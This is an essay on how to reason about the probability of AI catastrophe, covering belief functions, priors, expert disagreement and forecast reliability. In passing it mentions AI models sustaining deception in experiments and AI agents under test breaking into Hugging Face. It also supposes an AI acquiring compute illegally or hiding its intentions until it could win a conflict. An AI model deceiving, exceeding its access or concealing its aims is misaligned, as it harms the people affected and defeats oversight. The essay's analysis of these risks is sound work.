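People often call the probability of an AI catastrophe "P(doom)". *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The brief uses the theory of belief functions, or Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

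Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Since two sides are blank, at most four can have a star, so the *plausibility* of rolling one is 4/6. The gap comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had seen all six, belief and plausibility would both equal the probability.

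Suppose an analyst divides a total of 1 into 0.1 that she commits to AI catastrophe, 0.3 that she commits to no catastrophe, and 0.6 that she leaves uncommitted. Her belief in catastrophe is 0.1. Its plausibility is everything she has not committed against it, which is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. For no catastrophe, belief is 0.3 and plausibility is 0.9. The two beliefs add up to only 0.4, whereas the probabilities of the two outcomes would have to add up to 1.

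This makes sense for some kinds of evidence. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports Mustard's guilt to degree 0.8, but it doesn't support his innocence to degree 0.2, because an unreliable witness may still have accused the right man.

"Plausibility" in this theory is an upper figure that shows how much the evidence leaves open, and has little to do with Williamson's intrinsic plausibility. If all you know about a lottery is that ticket 417,223 won, you have no evidence against the hypothesis that someone rigged it for that ticket. The hypothesis therefore has a plausibility of 1 in Lohn's sense, though it is very implausible in Williamson's. The theory's "belief" is not a credence either.

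The extra figures can show where people disagree. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.001, and concerned participants put it at 0.25. He shows that both groups could assign the same belief, 0.0005, to catastrophe. The sceptics might commit 0.4995 against catastrophe and leave 0.5 open, while the concerned group commits 0.0015 against it and leaves 0.998 open. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. The study didn't collect these extra figures, so nobody knows whether this is what the groups meant.

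### Where the prior comes back

Belief functions avoid the prior in one respect. Someone with no evidence leaves the whole total uncommitted, so every open question starts with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. This is true however she divides up the futures, so there is no partition problem. Belief functions also avoid inertia. If she then gets evidence worth 0.1 for catastrophe and 0.3 against, her beliefs for and against it become 0.1 and 0.3, whereas a committee containing every possible prior would still cover the whole range.

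The difficulty returns when she needs a single probability. Lohn suggests dividing the 0.1 committed to catastrophe by the total committed, 0.4, which gives 0.25. He also remarks that ignorance is in effect a uniform prior, but the result of a uniform prior depends on how she divides the possibilities. Splitting the uncommitted 0.6 evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.4. Splitting it evenly among the four survival stories and destruction gives 0.1 + 0.12, or 0.22.

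Lohn's formula contains a rather extreme prior. For the die, it gives a probability of 1/3 of rolling a star, because it assumes that the hidden sides have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. This is Carnap's method with λ = 0, or no imaginary observations. An analyst who used it after seeing only one side, with a star on it, would be certain that all six sides had stars. With λ = 2, each hidden side has a star with probability 2/5, and the probability of rolling a star is 0.37. With a very large λ, the probability of rolling a star is close to 0.42.

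Combining experts raises the same problem. Suppose that one expert puts catastrophe at 15% and another at 20%. Lohn considers what happens to the remaining 85% and 80%:

| What the remainder means | Method of combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |

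A total of 0.29 falls on combinations where the experts contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule treats it as ignorance.

Dempster's figure of 4.2% is lower than either expert's own figure. That is right if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence brought them down to 15% and 20%. But if both started at 1% and independent evidence raised them to 15% and 20%, the likelihood ratios are about 17.5 and 24.75, and someone with both pieces of evidence should give catastrophe a probability of about 81%. The experts report the same figures in both cases, so the difference between 4.2% and 81% comes entirely from the prior.

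A defender of belief functions can reply that an expert whose evidence raised her probability of catastrophe from 1% to 15% should not have committed 0.85 against catastrophe, because she should report only what her evidence shows. That is good advice, but she can follow it only if she knows her prior, since otherwise she can't tell how much of her figure came from the evidence. If the two experts have read the same articles, their evidence isn't independent and neither rule is appropriate. Lohn recommends a kind of averaging in that case.

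We also have to ask where the 0.1 and 0.3 came from. With the die, they would come from counting equally likely sides, and with the witness they might come from her record. Lohn mentions experimental evidence that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time, but also that experts don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond. An analyst who thinks that laboratory behaviour will probably carry over to more powerful systems, and that institutions will probably react too slowly, will commit more of the total to catastrophe on this evidence than one who doesn't. She would have made the same judgements in choosing a probability. Lohn accepts that obtaining accurate figures is as hard as before, and defends the method as a better way to think and communicate about risk. This seems a fair defence of reporting 0.1 and 0.7 instead of a bare 0.25, since the pair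 shows how much of the analyst's answer is ignorance.

He also expects that high plausibility figures may lead governments to take stronger action. But a figure may be high only because we know little. Suppose someone claims that a ban on AI would doom humanity, because we would need advanced AI to survive some other threat. If there is little evidence against this claim, it may have a plausibility of 0.7 too. A policymaker choosing between allowing and banning the research needs to know which danger is more probable, and she can't learn that from two plausibilities of 0.7.

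## The dispute over AI catastrophe, and how much of it rests on prior plausibility

On Williamson's theory, the probability of AI catastrophe that a policymaker needs is P(catastrophe | everything we know). The prior, P(catastrophe), sets aside all our evidence, even the evidence that computers exist. Nobody has a clear opinion about how high that prior is, and people who argue about AI don't try to form one. When they call catastrophe "antecedently implausible", they mean implausible given what we know about species, machines, governments and earlier predictions of disaster, but before considering the particular arguments about AI.

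We can write this down by splitting what we know into a background b and some newer evidence n. If h is the hypothesis, then

P(h | b and n) / P(not-h | b and n) = [P(h | b) / P(not-h | b)] × [P(n | h and b) / P(n | not-h and b)].

P(h | b), which we can call the antecedent probability, takes the place that the prior had in the original rule. It already reflects a lot of evidence, and how much depends on where we draw the line between b and n.

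Suppose Ann counts the last fifteen years of AI research as new evidence. She puts the antecedent odds on catastrophe at 1 to 10,000 and thinks the research multiplies them by 100. Ben counts the same research as background, so he puts the antecedent odds at 1 to 100 and sees hardly any new evidence. Both end up at about 1%. Ann will call catastrophe an implausible claim with strong evidence behind it, and Ben will call it a fairly plausible claim with little evidence, although they disagree only about whether to count the research as evidence or background.

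Combining Ann's odds with Ben's view of the evidence leaves out the research and gives 1 in 10,000. Combining Ben's odds with Ann's view of the evidence counts the research twice and gives even odds. So anyone who claims both that catastrophe is antecedently implausible and that the evidence for it is weak has to divide prior from evidence in the same way for both claims.

### Thorstad's two claims

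David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of longtermism (roughly, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long-term future), makes both claims. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) applies the same kind of argument to several claims that longtermists rely on. One is that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk (a risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss) which we can reduce. He thinks such claims are not very plausible before we consider the evidence, so we should start from a low probability. He also thinks that nobody has offered enough evidence for them, so we should stay close to that probability.

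Thorstad admits that this depends on priors. On their bioethics podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*), Pierson and Gibert asked him what makes a claim extraordinary. He answered that he just means it is implausible, and that if you ask him why it is implausible, "we're mostly back to priors".

He does have reasons, though. Many species last for millions of years, and a species that lasts a million years on average has an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, far below the 10% or 20% that some longtermists suggest for humanity. The only mammal species he can name that died out in a pandemic is a rat on a single island. He thinks asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war all turned out, on examination, to be unlikely to kill everyone. That leaves a few future technologies, such as AI, that we have little evidence about, and he compares the warnings about these to those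 of the boy who cried wolf.

These are facts about the world, so they belong to the background. Their relevance to AI is limited because none of those species built a machine that could outthink it. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a sensible estimate of the risk from causes that have always existed, but a new cause would add to that risk, and we can't work out by how much from the fossil record.

The argument from failed alarms needs more care. Suppose we start with eleven possible causes of human extinction this century, AI and ten others. Each has a probability of 1%, and at most one can happen, so the total is 11%. Then we rule out the other ten. If this tells us nothing else about AI, its probability rises from 1% to about 1.1%, and the total falls from 11% to the same figure. Keeping the total at 11% and moving it all onto AI would be a mistake. As Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, that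 would make sense only if we already had good evidence that something was going to cause a catastrophe this century.

But Thorstad also thinks that the figure for AI should itself be much lower, and for this he must also infer from the failed alarms that people who worry about such risks tend to overestimate their probability. That inference is fair, but it applies to AI only if AI is like a supervolcano in the relevant way. Someone could reply that AI is different because people are spending billions of dollars to make it more capable.

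Pierson also pointed out that extraordinary claims are sometimes true. In 1750, people would have found it absurd that anyone would ever walk on the moon. She granted that there were probably thousands of false extraordinary claims for every true one. Thorstad replied that what matters is how well we can tell the true ones from the false ones.

We can illustrate his reply with numbers. Suppose that one in every thousand claims of this sort is true, and that careful people accept 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of a thousand claims, they will accept on average about 0.9 true ones and 50 false ones, so a claim they accept still has a probability of less than 2%. If they accept only one false claim in a thousand, the probability is 47%. So Thorstad's conclusion requires the worried people to make mistakes fairly often, in an area where checking is very hard, but it doesn't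 require them to be foolish.

### One per cent and the size of the stakes

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad mainly objects to a reply he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". Some longtermists say that their claims deserve at least a nontrivial probability, and that this is enough because so much is at stake, without arguing that the claims are plausible or well supported.

One of his examples comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, the expected number is 10^48, so lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 saves 10^28 lives in expectation. Another comes from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who writes that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation.

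Thorstad replies that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. His example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would readily give it a probability below 10^-100. Countless strong claims about the distant future are incompatible with one another, as the versions of "all emeralds are grue" are, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. So 1% isn't a modest default, and anyone who proposes it needs to argue for it. And if a conclusion needs three claims, each with a probability of 1% given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of one in a million.

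Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his numbers were illustrations for people whose priors are close enough to his. He had in mind a published paper in which Thorstad called the arguments for the "time of perils" hypothesis inconclusive. This hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for a very long time. Chappell argues that a claim can deserve a probability of 1% without conclusive support. He also thinks the time of carols is nowhere near as credible as the time of perils.

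Both of them seem right about the point they care about most. The probability of catastrophe isn't negligible just because the case for it is inconclusive, but that doesn't make it 1%. They still disagree about how plausible the hypothesis is, as another commenter said. The size of the stakes can't help settle this, because a hypothesis doesn't become more probable when more depends on it.

Chappell makes a separate argument about AI in Chappell, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He wants to show that it is unreasonable to dismiss the risk confidently, and he tries to assume as little as possible:

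1. Humanity will develop superintelligent AI sooner or later, and we can't be confident that it is more than a decade away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
2. We can't be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if progress is gradual, humanity might slowly lose control of its future.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of this kind.

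He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions. His argument doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, and isn't meant to, but it commits him to a rough minimum. If "we can't be confident" means at least a 10% chance that humanity wouldn't survive, then the probability of catastrophe from superintelligence that arrives within five years is at least 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. If it means at least a 1% chance, the minimum is 0.01%.

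One commenter rejected the 1%. He argued that the prior probability of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is much less than 1%, because there are so many possible decades, and that current language models are poor evidence because they lack abilities that superintelligence would need. His first argument uses the principle of indifference again. If we spread the probability evenly over the next hundred decades, each gets 1%, and if we spread it over the next thousand, each gets 0.1%, but we have no basis for choosing how many decades to count.

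Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress, when a fair number of experts think it could come soon. He found it incredible to deny that the present is among the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science, or even the fifty greatest. If superintelligence were equally likely to arrive in each of a hundred such periods, the probability for this one would be 1%, or 2% if there were fifty.

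The commenter had a good historical example, however. In 1843, Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas about the Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. Progress must have looked very fast to her, but the first general-purpose electronic computer came only in 1945. Chappell accepted the example. He thinks Lovelace should have considered rapid progress more likely in her own time than in other decades, even if it was 99% likely that people would soon hit an obstacle.

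Another reader defended a smaller figure. He supposed a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, or 2.5% per decade, and divided this by five for the next decade to allow for the slow start. That leaves 0.5%, which he still thought worth worrying about. Here too, the method requires a figure for the century, and he suspected that 25% might be much too high.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against assuming a floor of this kind. It claims that people on all sides assume that if a bad event has happened before, an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude worse must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. It argues that small systems often do have such a floor, but that many large ones, even very complex ones, do not. This is a useful warning against moving straight from "AI has caused accidents" to "AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone". But whether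 civilization is one of those large systems depends on how disasters spread through it, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

### How to tell who is right

Thorstad thinks catastrophe is implausible enough to need much stronger evidence, and Chappell thinks it is plausible enough to take seriously now. If uniqueness is true, at most one exact probability is right for anyone with their evidence. We can check their judgements as we checked the Holocaust denier's, by comparing them with other judgements they make.

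One reader of Chappell's post asked why we should defer to the computer scientists who expect human-level AI soon, when far more professors believe in Hinduism. If respect requires giving at least a 1% chance to any claim that many clever people accept, the reader argued, we should also give 1% to a great many religions. Another reader answered that a religion of this kind conflicts with science, whereas human-level AI doesn't, and that some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it. This seems a good defence of the claim that such AI is possible, but a weaker defence of the claim that it would destroy us, since no company has that as its goal.

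We could also look at how similar predictions have turned out. Pierson suggested to Thorstad that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have a decent record because they worried about pandemics before COVID and about AI before most people did. Thorstad replied that they had made the more extreme prediction of pandemics and AI systems that could end humanity, for which there is still little evidence. He added that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, once thought self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone unless we built superintelligence first.

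So the record looks good if we classify the predictions as "warnings about new dangers" and bad if we classify them as "predictions of the end of humanity". Both labels are accurate, and as with green and grue, the events alone can't determine which one to use when we project the record into the future. Most of us would probably say that the second is more relevant to a question about extinction. But predictions of the end of humanity can only ever have a record of failure, since nobody would be around to count a success, so a hundred failures count for less than a hundred failed election predictions would. They still count against anyone who thought extinction was likely each time.

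These comparisons can show that a judgement is careless or inconsistent, and they may justify some confidence that one in a billion is too low or that 90% is too high. But they would not let us decide whether the antecedent probability is 0.1% or 1%.

### Two theories and one record

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from 2026, argues that the evidence accumulating each year won't settle the dispute. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it, given the evidence. The probability that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because astronomers agree about how orbits work and each new observation narrows the estimate, whatever they thought to begin with.

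For AI, people disagree about how the world works. The author illustrates this with a dispute between Yudkowsky, who compared advanced AI to an asteroid on its way to Earth, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. They represent two ways of thinking, and the author doesn't claim that either has a complete model of the future. On both views, the world should look much as it does today, and we would expect another year without a catastrophe whether or not AI will eventually kill us. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds stay close to the prior odds.

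The author then asks where the prior comes from, and uses an idea from computer science. Suppose we write each theory as a computer program and halve its probability for every extra bit of length. But a theory that is short in one programming language may be long in another.

Suppose theories on which AI is very dangerous are ten bits shorter than their rivals in Yudkowsky's language and ten bits longer in Bostrom's. The odds on the dangerous theories are then 1,024 to 1 in the first language and 1 to 1,024 in the second. If catastrophe has a probability of 90% on the dangerous theories and 1% on the others, its overall probability is about 90% in the first language and 1.1% in the second. The length of a translation from one language into the other limits this gap. But Carnap's vocabulary had the same problem of dependence on language, and the author's remedy for it isn't a better language.

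A commenter objected by imagining aliens who see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for their planet, which nothing large has ever hit. Surely they could work out that they will probably die, even though this would be unprecedented. The commenter saw no reason why we couldn't reason the same way about AI, since we know an enormous amount about algorithms, economics and politics. People on both sides support their views with facts of this kind, and an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience should be able to resolve the dispute.

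The author agreed about the aliens, because they know how gravity works. But people disagree about the mechanism for AI, and if two theories both fit everything we have seen, unlimited patience doesn't give us data to distinguish them. This reply is correct if two such theories exist, but it doesn't explain how they came to fit so well.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose that before this, optimism and pessimism about AI each came in five equally plausible versions. Suppose also that one version of optimism and four versions of pessimism implied that something like this would happen by now, and the rest ruled it out. Every surviving version fits the record perfectly, so the likelihood ratio between any two survivors is 1. But optimism has kept a fifth of its probability and pessimism has kept four fifths, so the odds on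 pessimism have quadrupled.

So the argument goes wrong if we apply it only to the theories that are left. They fit the record because we have already ruled out the theories that don't, and the effect of the evidence is how much probability each side lost when we did so. The figures of one in five and four in five are made up. An optimist may say that she always expected break-ins of this sort and that they have little to do with extinction. If she did expect them, her view has lost no probability. But if she adopted this version afterwards, it was only part of her original view and should have only that part's probability.

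*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* has a second argument that fits such events better. People with different frameworks may agree that an event matters but update in opposite directions. Its example is a new model that finds many unknown security flaws. Someone who thinks like Yudkowsky may conclude that AI is becoming more powerful faster than we are learning to control it, so catastrophe is now more likely. Someone on the other side may conclude that governments will heed the warning and act in time, so catastrophe is less likely. The break-in at Hugging Face can also be read both ways.

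If this keeps happening, more evidence may not bring people together. Suppose two people's views start ten steps apart, and each new event moves them one step closer or one step further apart. If every event brings them closer, they agree after ten events. If 40% of events push them apart, the gap closes by only 0.2 steps per event on average, and agreement takes about fifty events. If 49% do, it takes about five hundred. If more than half do, they will probably never agree.

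But the two readings of the break-in lead to different predictions. If it was a useful warning, companies should tighten their controls and incidents should become rarer or less serious. If it was a sign that control is failing, incidents should become more serious despite those efforts. We can check this within a few years, and the result will make it clearer how to interpret the break-in. Some evidence is harder to use in this way. If a company assesses its current models and finds that the risk from misalignment is low, this fits the view that the problem is manageable, but it also fits the view that the danger comes from later, more powerful systems, since on that view current models should look fairly safe.

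How much any of this matters depends on how far the likelihood ratio is from 1. Take a sceptic whose antecedent probability for AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.001, and a worried person whose figure is 0.3. Here is what happens to them if they agree about the strength of the new evidence:

| Likelihood ratio | The sceptic, starting at 0.001 | The worried person, starting at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
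| 10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

Evidence of strength 10 would be quite impressive, but it would raise the sceptic's probability only to about 1%. She would need evidence of strength 430 to reach the worried person's starting probability. Evidence does at least shift the range between them, unlike the range of a committee that includes every possible prior. After strong evidence, the two would still disagree about the probability but might agree that reducing the risk is worth a lot of money.

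The essay proposes that the two sides look for precursors, events that both agree must come before a catastrophe. They would also have to agree in advance which way each event should move their opinions. One precursor it suggests is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own initiative.

Suppose the sceptic and the worried person agree that such an event has a 50% chance of happening each year if a catastrophe is on its way, and a 1% chance each year otherwise. If it happens in the first year, the likelihood ratio is 50, and the sceptic moves from 0.1% to about 5% while the worried person moves from 30% to about 96%. If five years pass without it, the worried person instead drops from 30% to about 1.4%. A year without the event would then become informative, because they would know what to look for.

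Getting them to agree on the 50% is difficult. A worried person who expects AI systems to hide their intentions until it is too late would give precursors a much lower probability, and five quiet years would hardly change her view. Unlike the man's belief in a perfect forgery, her expectation isn't an arbitrary addition that protects her theory from the evidence, because an AI system might well wait until it could win a conflict with humanity. The plausibility of catastrophe without warning is again a question about P, but a much narrower one than we started with.

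The author's last argument is about the definition of catastrophe. Many people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, because humanity might still recover later. The author proves that any computer program that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" must therefore make some mistakes, and that making fewer requires a longer program.

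The theorem is less worrying than it sounds. In the author's account, each extra bit of length can at best halve the error, so the theorem allows a 100-bit definition, which is shorter than a typical sentence, to have an error of about 1 in 10^30. The problem doesn't arise for "everyone is dead by 2100". People who give a probability should still say which event they mean, since extinction and the permanent loss of our potential are different events.

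### Credences without a track record

Governments can't wait for the two sides to agree, so they may turn to experts who publish figures for the probability of catastrophe. These figures are the experts' credences, and we need a further reason to think they match the probability on the evidence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is such a reason. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster might justify a figure to a sceptic. She might rely on past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case is similar enough to extinction through AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps us judge whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

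Alternatively, she might rely on a theory, as scientists can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how large an impact has to be to ruin global agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments develop, so the forecaster is left with her own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess expressed as a number.

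Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to distinguish from it on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds. The forecasts are almost four years old, and the participants might answer differently today.

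Other published figures are hard to compare with these because they concern different events:

| Whose credence | Event and period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median) | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (median) | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | AI destroys humanity within the next few thousand years | At least 5% |
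| The philosopher Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause in about a century | 1 in 6 |
| Thorstad, when he had to give a figure | The same | About a hundred times lower than Ord's |
| A commenter on Chappell's post | Human extinction within ten years | 1 in 10 million |

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her figure for "doom" was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's figure were about a thousand times lower. So people who agree on a number may still disagree about whether it is large.

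Thorstad also doubts that these forecasts track anything. He told Pierson and Gibert that predicting well over six months or two years doesn't show that someone can predict the end of humanity. He thinks the forecasters' answers are spread out as we would expect if they were mostly noise. He adds that averaging doesn't help, because high answers dominate the mean. If nine people say 0.001% and one says 10%, the mean is about 1%. This is a fair objection to means but not to medians, which don't depend on how extreme the highest answers are.

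We usually decide which forecasters to trust by checking their record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this can't work for AI catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters predict a great many events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

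Their forecasts differ for only about one event in a hundred, and even there their scores differ little. Averaged over all events, the better forecaster's advantage is on the order of 1 in 10,000 on the logarithmic score and 1 in a million on the Brier score, two common scoring rules. The number of forecasts needed to detect this advantage grows with its inverse square, so it would take something like a hundred million forecasts on the logarithmic score, or a trillion on the Brier score, to show that the first forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can't detect people who systematically exaggerate tiny risks.

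That holds for the mixture of events they describe, but we could instead ask the second forecaster only about rare events. Suppose she gives 1% to each of a thousand independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. By her own figures, the probability that none of them happens is about 1 in 23,000, yet almost certainly none will. So a thousand well-chosen questions can show that she exaggerates. It is still hard to know whether her exaggeration about, say, rare accidents carries over to AI, which is again the problem of finding similar cases.

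They also think that scoring rules encourage high answers. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% for an event that then happens. And a forecaster who gives equal weight to "almost zero" and "2%" does best to report the average, about 1%, even though she thinks the risk is as likely as not to be negligible. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting or AI research. These points give some reason to think that published credences are too high, although Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons the credences might be too low. They think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

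They argue that a democratic government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them, and that it can't do so with a number nobody can explain. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence. This is a claim about politics, and it may be correct even if the risk is large. Williamson could agree with all of it and still point out that a bad justification for "5%" doesn't show that 5% is wrong. But a government can act only on what somebody can work out, so a probability that nobody knows is not much more use to it than none.

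Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that it is useful to assign probabilities to rare and unique events, including for policy. She works for Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, and sees forecasts as a complement to other methods, such as planning for several scenarios, not a replacement. One reason she gives is accountability, since forecasts let us find out who consistently predicts AI progress well. This supports forecasts about the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more of these, on AI milestones and economic effects, because people can build up a record on them. But it supports forecasts of extinction only if skill at near-term forecasting carries over to them.

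In place of numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across the range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this. If our evidence is too poor to say whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, it seems too poor to say that restrictions would raise it. The reader suggested that good policies should also help if the risk is high. This seems right, but it makes such policies harder to find, because a modest measure that suits a tiny risk may do almost nothing about a large one.

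Another reader pointed out that a single probability of catastrophe is the wrong figure for a policymaker to use. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid heading for the Earth, and everyone is sure that we will deflect it. The probability of extinction is then close to zero, but only because we will act, so it would be absurd to cancel the mission because the risk is so low. The probability of AI catastrophe given everything we know likewise takes into account how governments and companies will probably respond. As with Grossi's failed ban, the useful figures are the probability of catastrophe if we adopt a policy and the probability if we don't. An error that affects both equally, such as an antecedent probability that is ten times too high, often won't change which is higher.
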